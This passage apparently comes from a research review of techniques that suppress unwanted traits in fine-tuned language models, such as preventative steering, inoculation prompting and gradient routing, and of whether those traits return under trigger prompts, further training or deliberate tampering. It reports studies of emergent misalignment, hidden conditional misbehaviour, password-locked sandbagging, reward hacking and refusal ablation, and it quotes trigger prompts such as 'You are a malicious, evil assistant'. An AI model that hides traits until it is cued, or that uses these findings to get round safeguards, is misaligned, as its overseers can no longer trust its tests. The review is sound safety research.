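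Reward shaping does not prescribe how the model reaches the target behavior, and it gave the most consistent improvements in refusal across models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. It still depends on separating the target from related concepts. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to suppress one formatting habit, such as bold text, most methods also suppressed others, such as tables and emoji. Making a model more playful worked well, but attempts to prevent sycophancy only on physics questions gave no statistically reliable improvement. The original model was already sycophantic on other topics, and the dataset contained few examples that could distinguish sycophancy about physics from sycophancy in general.

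### Gradient routing

Gradient routing controls where in the network a model learns something, so that the developer can remove it later. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), each training example has a mask that multiplies the gradient in different parts of the network. The mask is usually 1 where learning is allowed and 0 elsewhere. The forward pass can stay unchanged.

As a toy example, suppose the activation is the sum of two parts, a + b, both starting at 0, and that examples of the trait require a total of 1. The developer masks the gradient so that these examples update only b. Training brings b to 1 and leaves a at 0, so deleting b removes the trait. Strong preventative steering, by contrast, pushes a below its starting value. Masking the gradient resembles the method of Riché and colleagues, who teach the trait to a separate adapter and then discard the adapter.

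Routing may also handle some unlabelled trait examples. If b already supplies 1 and stays active on such an example, the loss is zero and a learns nothing from it. With filtering, an example that slips through trains the whole model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested an improved form of routing, selective gradient masking, with deliberately imperfect labels. The method was used to remove one language from a model trained on two, and biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. In both cases, it gave a better balance between what the model forgot and what it kept than data filtering or an earlier form of gradient routing.

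*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to existing mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. The procedure has three parts:

1. Freeze everything except the routers and the experts they choose between.
2. On hazardous text, update only a designated set of removable experts and the routers.
3. On general text, update only the original experts and the routers, and prevent the routers from choosing the removable experts.

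The third step trains the original experts to do the general work alone. Their existing hazardous knowledge is meant to decay because nothing in training reinforces it. This step also loses the safety margin in the toy example. If hazardous text is labeled as general, the removable experts are switched off when the model trains on it, so the original experts learn from it instead.

These later studies use routing to remove knowledge, which is easier to label than a trait. A passage about viruses is easy to recognise as biology, but whether a compliment is flattery depends on whether the work being praised deserved it. A developer who wanted to route sycophancy into a removable part of the model would first need a reliable way to label the answers or tokens that express it.

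## Whether the trait is absent or returns with a reminder of training

Preventative steering adds a vector during training and inoculation prompting adds an instruction, and the released model runs without either. A released model that doesn't show the trait may never have learned it, or may have learned to show it only when a prompt resembles the training context. Ordinary test questions wouldn't reveal the second possibility.

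Researchers have mostly studied the second possibility, that the trait returns with a reminder of training, in work on inoculation prompting. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog treats preventative steering as a variant of that method. But the two methods produce quite different gradients, so a result for one is only a rough guide to the other.

### Inoculation prompting

In the simplest test, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example. Once they removed the instruction, the model almost never answered in Spanish but still often wrote in capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, the result was reversed. They also trained models on a mix of half Spanish and half French answers. Without any instruction in training, the model used Spanish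 about 60% of the time, but when only the Spanish half carried the instruction, the model reliably answered in French.

The approach also reduced emergent misalignment. When "You are a malicious, evil assistant" preceded every training example, GPT-4.1 still learned to write insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The same prompt also reduced misalignment from a dataset of reward hacks and from the one about odd tastes in art and music.

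The prompt has to describe the behaviour. Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo prompt that closely matched the wording of an effective one but didn't mention the errors in the code, and it gave no protection. They also built a dataset in which the code was insecure only when the request contained a particular string. An instruction to be evil only when "an unusual token" appears greatly weakened this trigger, even though it didn't name the string. The plain evil prompt weakened it much less.

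A two-stage experiment suggests that the prompt works through associations the model already has. Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob". In the second stage, that sentence kept the model from learning to answer in Spanish in general about as well as a direct instruction did. Protection was weaker with a second persona, Alice, whom they had linked to capital letters. Choosing a prompt in advance involves some guesswork, since the Anthropic post reports only a noisy correlation between how strongly a prompt draws out a behaviour and how well it inoculates against it. The post also reports that longer training sometimes weakens the protection.

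Tan and colleagues also found that an inoculated model could again produce broadly misaligned answers when given the prompt "You write secure code". They suggested that inoculated models might learn to show the trait only when a cue is present.

### Models that pass ordinary tests

Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. They looked for it after three interventions that seem to work in ordinary tests: mixing harmless examples into the bad data, fine-tuning on harmless examples afterwards, and changing the training prompts so that the bad behaviour looks acceptable. Their poisonous fish recipes were one case of mixing. The table shows other cases, with the percentage of answers that were misaligned. In the first three rows, the reminder is a system prompt that tells the model to write its answer as a Python string. In the last row, the reminder is wording that presents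 the question as class material.

| Training | Model | Ordinary test | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | near 0 | 0.4 |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0 | 7.1 |

A small amount of ordinary chat in the training mixture was enough to hide the trait. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o showed the trait less than 0.4% of the time in the ordinary test. With the Python reminder, the rate was 25.0%, barely higher than with 20% insecure code. The rate depended less on the amount of insecure code than on whether the test resembled it.

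The misaligned answers extended beyond code. When a question about gender roles included the teaching wording, GPT-4.1 answered that women belong in the kitchen. But the effect varies between models. GPT-4o trained on the same teaching requests gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with that wording.

Dubiński and colleagues cite a similar result from a more realistic setting. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave safety training to models that had learned to hack their rewards. Misalignment disappeared from chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

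Dubiński and colleagues left preventative steering outside the scope of their study because developers don't commonly use it in production.

### Triggers after inoculation

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the evil inoculation prompt, then tried other system prompts. Harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" drew misaligned answers from this model, but not from the original model or one trained on secure code. A prompt that encouraged political incorrectness was especially effective at drawing out misaligned answers.

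Another experiment mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 whose answers match details of Adolf Hitler's life, such as his favourite composer. The questions in those 90 examples all asked for the answer in an unusual format. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used that format. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", which suppressed the persona in nine of them when there was no system prompt.

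Restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%, so under that prompt the behaviour was more common after inoculation than after ordinary fine-tuning. The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced the persona 0% of the time in some models and 90% in others. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often triggered it. But a different inoculation prompt, about answering as a well-known person of the 20th century might, suppressed the persona in every run, and only closely similar prompts brought it back.

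Training a model on its own answers, as reinforcement learning does, reduced the trait's return in some models. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions with obvious lies, using an inoculation prompt that asked for them. With the prompt restored after training, misaligned answers to unrelated questions reached 21.6% if another model had written the lies and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. After training on its own lies, GPT-4.1 also showed no misalignment under a harmless or an opposite version of the prompt. Training on self-written lies also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

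The other feature is written reasoning. After training on lies without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time under the restored prompt, compared with 3.1% when the training examples included the reasoning behind each lie. The rate was 6.3% when the researchers kept the markers around the reasoning but deleted its content, so some of the improvement may come from the format. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that reasoning such as "the user wants an incorrect answer" explains the lie in the same way an inoculation prompt does. The production training where MacDiarmid and colleagues found inoculation effective had both features, which may partly explain their better results.

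### Which prompts work as triggers

It is hard to tell from its wording why a request for secure code would bring back misalignment. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation in the model's activations. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on five sets of bad advice with the evil inoculation prompt, then tested them under a range of system prompts. With no system prompt, an average of 1.2% of the 7B models' answers were misaligned. Restoring the inoculation prompt raised this to 48.1%, and prompts for risky advice or unusual tips also increased it.

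For each prompt t, they recorded the activation h at the last token before the answer, over a separate set of questions q. They compared it with μ, the average activation at the same position in the inoculated training examples:

similarity(t) = average over q of cos(h(q, t), μ)

They then tested whether prompts with higher similarity brought back more of the behaviour. For comparison, they also measured how close each prompt's text was to the inoculation prompt, using a separate model that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. They repeated the experiment with models inoculated against capital letters. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means a measure orders the prompts exactly by how strongly they trigger the behaviour.

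| Behaviour | Model | Similarity of activations | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Emergent misalignment | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The negative values for capitals make sense because a prompt that forbids capitals closely resembles one that demands them, while a prompt to write like a public announcement doesn't mention them. The activation measure had an advantage because Kwon and colleagues searched for the layer where it worked best. They note that a correlation doesn't show that the similarity causes the behaviour to return.

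The finding suggests that, after preventative steering, prompts could trigger the trait if they move the model's activations in the same direction as the vector did. "You are an evil assistant" is an obvious candidate, because researchers compute the evil vector from answers given under that prompt.

In the toy model from the discussion of the training signal, steering with ε = 2 leaves the trait activation at −1. A prompt that shifts the activation by 2 brings it to 1, the level that fits the training data. A prompt that shifts it by 1 brings it only to 0, but would bring the original model to 1. The toy model therefore predicts that a steered model needs a larger shift than the original model to show the trait, but will show it in full if a prompt shifts the activation by as much as the steering did.

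### Steering compared with prompting

In 2026, a small team on a research fellowship compared the two methods in four settings, averaging its main results over three training runs. They tested how well each method suppresses a trait, whether reversing the method strengthens the trait, and whether the trait returns when the prompt or vector is reapplied.

| Setting | Model | Suppressing the trait | Strengthening the trait | Inoculation prompt restored |
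|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in arithmetic | Gemma 2B | Steering better | Only steering worked | Less sycophancy after steering |
| Obvious lies | Qwen3-32B | Both fully effective | Neither worked | Less misalignment after steering |
| Reward hacks | Mistral Small 24B | Both fully effective | Only steering worked | About equal |
| Mixed languages | Mistral Small 24B | Steering better | Steering better | Smaller effect after steering |

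In the sycophancy setting, users propose solutions to problems about greatest common divisors. The solutions in the training data are all correct, so the model learns both to agree and to work through the problem. The test includes wrong solutions and measures how often the model accepts them. Steering during training reduced sycophancy more than inoculation did, without making the model worse at the problems. But the advantage depended on the source of the vector. A vector computed from prompts about this task almost eliminated sycophancy, while one from more general prompts did worse than inoculation.

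For obvious lies and reward hacks, the team added a standard evil vector and measured emergent misalignment. In the language setting, the team trained the model on mathematics answers in Spanish and French, and later also in German. A Spanish vector suppressed Spanish more than the best inoculation prompt did.

A developer can also strengthen a trait by subtracting its vector during training. In the toy model, ε = −1 leaves the activation at 2 after training, twice the level from ordinary fine-tuning, because the weights must compensate for the subtraction. In the three-language experiment, subtracting the Spanish vector sharply increased Spanish in the finished model, whereas the matching instruction, "never speak Spanish", reduced it. A negated instruction can apparently act like the instruction it negates, which fits the finding that opposite prompts can serve as triggers. But subtraction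 isn't reliable, since subtracting the evil vector during training on lies did not increase misalignment.

Vectors can also be combined. Adding the Spanish and French vectors almost eliminated both languages and left mostly German. Steering against Spanish alone produced more French than German, but also subtracting a tenth of the German vector made the two nearly equal. Inoculation prompts that combined instructions gave much weaker results, and those that included a negation could have the opposite of the intended effect.

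Restoring the inoculation prompt is an unfair test because only the inoculated models saw that prompt in training. A fairer test gives each model the cue it was trained with, so the team added the evil vector back to the steered models in the lies and reward-hack settings. This produced little misalignment. In the lies setting, however, the vector also elicited misalignment only weakly in the original and undefended models, so this result can't rule out a learned link between the vector and the trait. The team also tried the five system prompts they had used to compute the vector. Under these prompts, steered models were less misaligned on average than inoculated ones. This is better evidence because the prompts are close to the context that the vector imitates.

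### Objections to the comparison

In a reply to the comparison, a critic pointed out that both emergent misalignment settings relied on eight questions. Even without a defence, the models gave misaligned answers only 1.4% of the time after training on reward hacks and 2.6% after training on lies, so a fall to zero is a small change. An average of 1.4% over eight questions could come from a single question with a rate of 11% and seven with none. Sampling more answers to the same questions wouldn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. The critic added that when the discoverers of emergent misalignment wrote further questions for GPT-4o, the rate was about two thirds lower than on the original eight.

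This objection undermines the claim that both methods completely prevent emergent misalignment in these settings. It matters less for the results on sycophancy and languages, which don't depend on those eight questions.

The critic also asked whether the team had looked for surprising triggers or only for prompts that request the trait. Most of their tests use requests. The exceptions are a harmless version and an opposite version of the inoculation prompt in the lies setting. The critic noted that results from requests are also harder to interpret, because fine-tuning may change how readily a model follows instructions or refuses harmful ones. If a steered model stays polite under "You are an evil assistant", it may have lost the trait or become worse at following system prompts.

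Riché and colleagues searched for surprising triggers more systematically. For each of three set-ups, they wrote system prompts that negate the inoculation prompt, copy its sentence structure, reuse its keywords harmlessly, or mention the subject of the training data. They asked 48 questions instead of eight and collected 40 answers to each. Inoculated models showed the unwanted trait under all four kinds of prompt. Models trained with the simplest version of the frozen adapter showed no new triggers, but those trained with the version that kept the most of the wanted habit showed several.

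They also ran this test on preventative steering and concept ablation and report similar conclusions. They argue that a removable component should be safer than a prompt because users can't type an adapter back in once the developer detaches it. The same argument applies to a vector, but Kwon and colleagues' results weaken it, since a prompt may produce a similar internal state without exactly matching the removed component.

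### Changing the training contexts

If every training example carries the inoculation prompt, the model never sees the wanted behaviour without it. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, therefore include some examples without that prompt. They take the 5% of examples that show the wanted habit without the unwanted one and repeat them until they make up 25% of training. These clean examples carry varied prompts, including neutral ones and negations of the inoculation prompt, while the rest keep the inoculation prompt.

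Inoculating only the flawed examples and repeating the clean ones with different prompts reduced the unwanted trait under prompts that didn't ask for it, compared with inoculating everything. It also preserved more of the wanted habit on average. These results come from six set-ups with models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Repeating the clean examples helped even when they carried the inoculation prompt, but giving them different prompts helped more. If flawed examples are mistaken for clean ones, the trait appears much more under prompts that don't ask for it, but wrongly inoculating a clean example does little harm.

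The trait still returned when a prompt asked for it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced up to half of the flawed answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones, and the trait fell roughly in proportion. They also trained models to show the trait only when a password accompanied the inoculation prompt. Wrong or slightly altered passwords produced much less of the trait, so a company could limit it by deleting the password from users' requests. The model has still learned the trait, and the password is meant to control access to it.

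A developer could try the same idea with preventative steering by adding the vector only on flawed examples. Training on the clean examples without it would directly teach the model how to behave once the vector is removed.

### Installing the protection first

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) add an invented token to the model's vocabulary during midtraining, a stage between the original training and fine-tuning. They then train the model on about 300 million tokens of documents that describe AI systems behaving badly in a special mode named by this token and normally otherwise. When they fine-tune the model on harmful advice, the system prompt places it in that mode. They leave the token out when the model is used. Ordinary prompts are less likely to evoke a new token's meaning by accident because it has no earlier meaning, so in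 principle it should separate bad behavior from normal behavior more cleanly than an English instruction.

A 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model that had the preparation was misaligned outside the training domain at a rate of 0.17, compared with 0.41 for a model that received the same system prompts without it. On questions like those in training, the prepared model gave harmful advice at a rate of 0.21, compared with 0.49. Inoculation prompting did better on the advice questions and about equally well outside the training domain, so the extra work of preparation brought no advantage over it in this experiment.

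The behaviour also returned when O'Brien and colleagues told the finished model in ordinary English, without the invented token, that it was in one of three modes.

| Mode in the system prompt | Harmful advice | Misalignment elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Sandbox | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Simulation | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Quarantine | 0.51 | 0.37 |

Prompts containing the word "quarantine" brought back nearly all the misalignment that the method had prevented. The same prompts had almost no effect before the model was fine-tuned on harmful advice. The midtraining documents describe the mode in English, so the model probably learned to treat related words as signs of that mode.

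The content of the documents also mattered less than expected from how the method is meant to work. Documents about harmless quirks, such as relating every question to baking, cut misalignment outside the training domain by 13 points on average, compared with 20 for documents about unsafe behaviour. The settings that worked at 120 billion parameters did not work at 30 billion and worked only partly at 550 billion.

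### What a trigger test can establish

If a harmless prompt brings back a trait in the fine-tuned model but not in the original, the model has learned the trait and the defence has only confined it to certain contexts. Failing to bring the trait back is much weaker evidence that it is absent, because the test covers only the prompts tried. If none of 800 independent answers is misaligned, the true rate on that kind of prompt is probably below 0.4%. But 100 answers to each of eight questions aren't independent, and they are little evidence of how the model would answer other questions. Developers also won't know which reminders to try if they don't know which examples in the dataset are bad.

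A developer could use activations to narrow the search by measuring how close each of thousands of prompts brings the model to its training state, then generating answers only for the closest. For preventative steering, that state would be the average activation with the steering vector present. Kwon and colleagues tested only inoculated models, so a developer would first need to check whether the correlation holds for steered ones.

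Researchers have so far tested steered models with requests for the trait, the prompts used to derive the vector, the vector itself, variations on inoculation prompts, and prompts that mention the subject of the training data. None of these tests appears to have used a mixed dataset like those of Dubiński and colleagues, in which the subject or format distinguishes the bad examples from harmless ones. There is some reason to expect that reminders of the bad examples would also bring out the trait in steered models trained on such a dataset. When Grant and colleagues replaced the training system prompt, their steered model lost most of its remaining evil behaviour, so that behaviour already depended on context.

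The toy model suggests what might happen with the fish recipes. Suppose that the poisonous fish recipes fit best when total trait activation is 1 and the harmless recipes when it is 0, that the model can tell them apart, and that the developer adds ε to both during training. After training, the trait activation is 1 − ε for fish and −ε for everything else, so both values are lower but still differ by 1. At ε = 0.5, the trait would still appear in fish contexts, at half strength. At ε = 2, it would appear in neither context, but a weaker push towards evil in the prompt would be enough to bring it out when the subject was fish. Training on the recipes with an evil vector, then asking about a fishing trip, would test this.

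## Whether the change survives further training

Developers often fine-tune a model more than once. A company might suppress a trait in one round and teach the model a new task in the next, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it again. The later data may be unrelated to the trait or may reinforce it, and some people will train a model specifically to remove its safeguards. A change that survives training on unrelated data could still be undone by data that reinforce the trait.

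In the toy model of the training signal, preventative steering with ε = 2 on data that show the trait leaves the trait activation h at −1. If the loss on the next dataset doesn't depend on h, the gradient along h is zero and h stays at −1. Suppose instead that the next dataset fits best at h = 1, the developer trains on it without the vector, and each step closes 10% of the remaining gap. After t steps, h is 1 − 0.9ᵗ for the original model and 1 − 2 × 0.9ᵗ for the steered one.

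| Steps | Original model | Steered model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| 14 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| 30 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The steered model runs about seven steps behind the original and ends up in the same place, so steering only delays the trait.

This prediction assumes that the weights compensate for whatever the developer adds during training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a result by Drake and Eberstadt that fits the assumption. Steering a 7B model away from the misaligned persona during fine-tuning raised broad misalignment from 24% to 51%, while a random vector of the same length lowered it. Each condition had only one run.

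No published study appears to have fine-tuned a preventatively steered model again. The available evidence comes from related methods.

### Steering written into the weights

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, made steering a permanent part of a model and then fine-tuned the model. A layer adds Wz to the residual stream, where z is its input and W is a matrix of weights. Deleting the part of this output along a direction d of length 1 has the same effect as changing the matrix:

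W′ = W − a·ddᵀW

With a = 1, the layer's output has no component along d. A smaller a removes part of the component, and changing the minus sign to a plus amplifies it. The edit requires no training. It can only scale a component the layer already produces, so it can't reproduce the constant vector that preventative steering adds.

Glass and colleagues used this edit to stop models from refusing harmful requests and to make their answers shorter. They chose refusal because researchers understand it well and can measure it accurately. If the models start refusing harmful requests again, that is good for safety but means that the steering did not last.

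They edited five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then trained all the weights with either supervised or reinforcement learning. The supervised training used 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general dataset of instructions and answers. They estimate that about 0.1% of these, or roughly 260, were refusals. The reinforcement learning ran for about 420 steps, with a reward model that gives low scores to harmful answers. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

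| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then supervised | Edited, then reinforcement | Supervised, no edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97 | 8 | 63 | 8 | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 | 1 | 51 | 1 | 99 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98 | 4 | 45 | 3 | 96 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 12 | 86 | 14 | 98 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 | 10 | 79 |
| Mean | 90 | 6 | 61 | 7 | 94 |

To measure durability, they divide the effect that remains by the effect the edit had at first:

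preservation = (original − after fine-tuning) / (original − edited)

By this measure, refusal ablation lost an average of 69% of its effect under supervised training and 2% under reinforcement learning. But the measure compares each model with its original, and supervised training also changed the unedited models. After the same supervised training, the edited models still refused 33 percentage points less often than the unedited ones, about 39% of the initial gap. SOLAR appears to have reverted completely, but without the edit, the same training would have brought its refusal rate to 79%.

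The brevity edit survived further training better. It cut the average answer to a request for a very brief summary from 107.8 tokens to 60.7. The average was 68.6 after supervised training and 59.4 after reinforcement learning. Unedited models averaged 95.9 after the same reinforcement learning. All three Llama models kept the full effect under supervised training. SOLAR lost all of it and Qwen3-14B lost most of it, although Qwen's answers were so short to begin with that the edit had shortened them by only about 10 tokens.

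Glass and colleagues conclude that steering fades where the training data oppose it. OpenOrca contains explicit refusals but few examples that contradict brevity. SOLAR's brevity result doesn't fit this explanation well, and they didn't test the explanation by varying the share of refusals. They also warn against attributing the difference between the two set-ups to the training method, because the datasets differed and the reinforcement runs had fewer than half as many steps and one-tenth the learning rate.

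### How behaviour can return while the edit stays

The refusals returned with almost no sign in the weights that training had reversed the edit. Glass and colleagues measured how much of the original strength along d came back. The average over all 20 runs was 0.4%, and no run exceeded 2%. Even for refusal ablation under supervised training, where behaviour changed most, the average was only 1%. Across the runs, they found no significant correlation between how far the behaviour returned and how much of the original strength came back.

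Fine-tuning changed the weights along d about 2.9 times as much as along a random direction, but the change had a different pattern from the one the edit had removed. Suppose a layer has two inputs and its weights along d are (1, 0), so only the first input produces a refusal signal. The edit sets them to (0, 0). If fine-tuning then changes them to (0, 0.02), the layer writes along d again, but only in response to the second input, and the weight the edit removed is still zero.

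Further training can also restore a removed behavior through other parts of the network. Suppose harmful requests produce signals along both d and another direction, e, but only the signal along d causes later layers to produce a refusal. The edit removes the signal along d, so the model stops refusing. Training on a few hundred refusals can then teach the later layers to respond to e, and the model refuses again even though the edited weights haven't changed.

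Glass and colleagues suspect something like this but did not trace the route. They measured only the two types of matrix that held the edit. A simple test would be to delete d from the activations again, which should no longer stop the refusals if they use a new route. An earlier workshop version, *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, has the same design and reaches much the same conclusion. Its abstract reports that less than 2% of the edit was recovered and attributes the returning behaviour to "alternate pathways". The later paper reports an average recovery of 0.4% and acknowledges that those pathways remain unidentified.

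These percentages don't apply to preventative steering, because embedded steering changes the weights by a formula and stays in the model, while preventative steering leaves only what the weights learned while the vector was present. But Glass and colleagues' results suggest that later tests could mislead, since a steered model might keep a low projection onto the evil direction through further training and still become evil in another way. Grant and colleagues' steered model showed a milder version of this mismatch after only one round of training.

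### Training that rewards the trait

A harder test is to train the model further on data that teach the trait it was supposed to avoid. Kaczér and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Soligo and colleagues in which adding a term to the training loss suppressed emergent misalignment. After very little further training without that term, the model became generally misaligned.

A defence can also fail while it is still switched on. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on bad financial advice and used a sparse autoencoder to find 20 features at layer 20 that control the resulting misalignment. Strengthening these features made the original model misaligned, and weakening them made the fine-tuned model less so. They then trained the original model again with a penalty on each feature:

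penalty = λ × max(0, z − z₀)²

Here z is the feature's activity in the model being trained, and z₀ is its activity in a frozen copy. If z₀ is 2, a rise to 3 incurs a penalty of λ, and a fall to 1 incurs none. For features that become weaker in misaligned models, the penalty applies to falls instead of rises.

After one pass through the data, a penalty weight of λ = 100,000 reduced misaligned answers from 40% to 2.8%, although 12% of answers became incoherent. Longer training brought misalignment back. After two passes with λ = 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned even though the penalty had stayed near zero throughout, so the model became misaligned without strengthening the blocked features.

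Several experiments help locate the new route. Misalignment still returned when every layer after layer 20 was frozen, so it didn't depend on changes to those layers. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the layer-20 activations of each generated token with those of the original model, misaligned answers fell to zero. The signal must therefore pass through layer 20 along directions that the 20 features don't cover. A second search at that layer found new features with weaker control over misalignment, and blocking 100 features from both searches kept misalignment lower during longer training.

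Ustaomeroglu and Qu also compared their method with preventative steering and found that theirs better balanced safety with learning the task. They don't report this comparison for longer training, which might give a different result. A penalty blocks some of the ways a model can learn the trait but leaves the pressure to learn it in place, while a steering vector reduces part of that pressure for as long as it is applied. Grant and colleagues' evil score with steering was 23.6 after one pass and 33.3 after three. These figures come from separate runs, but they may show that the model also learns the trait under steering, only more slowly.

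When Grant and colleagues steered a model that was already evil, its final score hardly depended on its starting score. If that also holds at a steering coefficient of zero, a steered model that trains on the evil answers again without the vector should end up about as evil as one that was never steered, with a score of roughly 91. This is the best available reason to expect that the effect of preventative steering would not survive such training.

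The midtraining experiment by O'Brien and colleagues is more encouraging, because the protection came before the harmful fine-tuning and still reduced misalignment. But the system prompt during that fine-tuning contained the invented token, so part of the protection was active while the model learned the bad advice. If a later developer trained a preventatively steered model without the vector, no part of the steering would be active during that training.

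### Deliberate removal

Developers who release a model's weights also have to consider people who want to remove its safeguards. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, from harmless fine-tuning to training on harmful data. For each model and kind of tampering, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than 10%. A judge model rated the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1.

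Every model reached a worst-case score above 0.74. Five of them were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences, including the circuit-breaker model that Zou and colleagues released. After harmless fine-tuning, a later method that extends circuit breakers averaged 0.26, somewhat better than the undefended model's 0.35. After malicious tampering, both averaged 0.85. The figures for harmless fine-tuning come from the worst of the 40 settings, so ordinary users would probably see less damage.

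Another defended model was trained against simulated tampering, a method known as TAR. Its worst-case score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but its general-knowledge score was 0.18, compared with about 0.45. This loss of general ability makes the model less useful to everyone, including attackers.

Some defences work better against weaker attacks. Hossain and colleagues limited an attack to a few dozen training steps with 2% harmful data and tuned two defences against it. One reduced harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Against the full-strength attack, all the harmfulness scores were at least 0.82. Such a defence could still be useful to a company that controls its customers' fine-tuning and needs to limit the effect of a few harmful examples.

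Earlier evaluations reached similar conclusions. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) compared nine models and found every method of safety training vulnerable to tampering. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that the same research found circuit breakers to be the most tamper-resistant method available at the time, though that ranking doesn't mean they are secure. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) notes that none of the proposed methods had proved robust, including representation noising, which trains a model's activations on harmful text to resemble random noise. A review cited by Hossain and colleagues found, however, that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands of training steps or more, while independent testers put the best at several hundred.

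*Deep Ignorance* proposes filtering hazardous text out of the original training data, so that the model learns less that an attacker could later recover. Filtering seems less promising for traits, because a model needs to understand cruelty and flattery to discuss or recognise them, and that understanding probably makes the traits easy to teach.

However, some evidence suggests that a change can survive further training. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) used models that hide a capability unless the user gives a password. When the researchers added circuit breakers to this password lock, fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the hidden capability. This result covers four runs and a fixed set of methods, and the researchers acknowledge that stronger attacks break circuit breakers. The choice of measure can also exaggerate recovery. On another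 group's circuit-broken model, one method recovered 97% of the capability by a multiple-choice measure, but the model's written answers scored only 0.45 for coherence.

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) protected a model with 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned it on economics, and then tried to teach it a forbidden capability. The protected model scored 5.1% on the forbidden material, compared with 6.5% for an unprotected model after the same sequence. Without the economics training, the protected model scored 5.4%. The economics training therefore didn't weaken the defence, though the defence had only a small effect to begin with.

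Preventative steering was not designed to withstand an attacker who has the weights, and these results give little reason to expect that it would. For a developer who plans several rounds of training, it matters more how well the method holds up under ordinary training and under training that mildly encourages the trait.

### An experiment for preventative steering

A direct test would have two stages. In the first, researchers would prepare six versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

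- the original model
- a version trained on flawed medical advice
- a version trained on flawed medical advice with the evil vector
- a version trained on flawed medical advice with an inoculation prompt
- a version trained on correct medical answers
- a version trained on correct medical answers with the evil vector

The steering could follow the set-up of Riché and colleagues, with the vector at a single layer. The most informative comparison is between the two steered versions, because only one was trained on flawed advice. If that version later acquires the trait faster, it had probably learned something that tests after the first stage did not detect. For a fair comparison, the researchers would have to match the starting points. In the toy model, ε = 2 on flawed answers and ε = 1 on correct ones both leave h at −1, but with equal coefficients the two versions would start at different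 distances from the trait.

In the second stage, each version would train on each of five datasets, without any vector or prompt.

| Later dataset | Pressure towards the trait |
|---|---|
| Correct answers about economics | None, on a new subject |
| Correct medical answers | None, on the subject of the flawed advice |
| Economics with 1% flawed legal advice | Weak |
| Economics with 10% flawed legal advice | Moderate |
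| Flawed legal advice only | Strong |

Varying the share of bad examples would provide the controlled test of training pressure that Glass and colleagues call for. Legal advice is a better choice than more medical advice because a model could relearn the medical mistakes without becoming broadly misaligned.

The researchers would also need to test the models often during the second stage. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) followed models through 40 steps of training on insecure code. In the runs that produced emergent misalignment, the models had learned 93% of the task on average before the misalignment appeared. In one run, alignment barely changed for eight steps and then fell sharply. A single test at the end would miss a delay like the one in the toy model, so the main result should be the number of steps each version takes to reach a fixed rate of misaligned answers.

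At each checkpoint, the researchers would ask general questions with and without reminders of the medical data and score the answers for misalignment and coherence. They would also compute a new evil vector from the current model, since Zeng and colleagues leave open whether the traits that persona vectors reveal keep the same structure after fine-tuning. Steering against the new vector and then the old one would show whether a trait that returns does so along the original direction.

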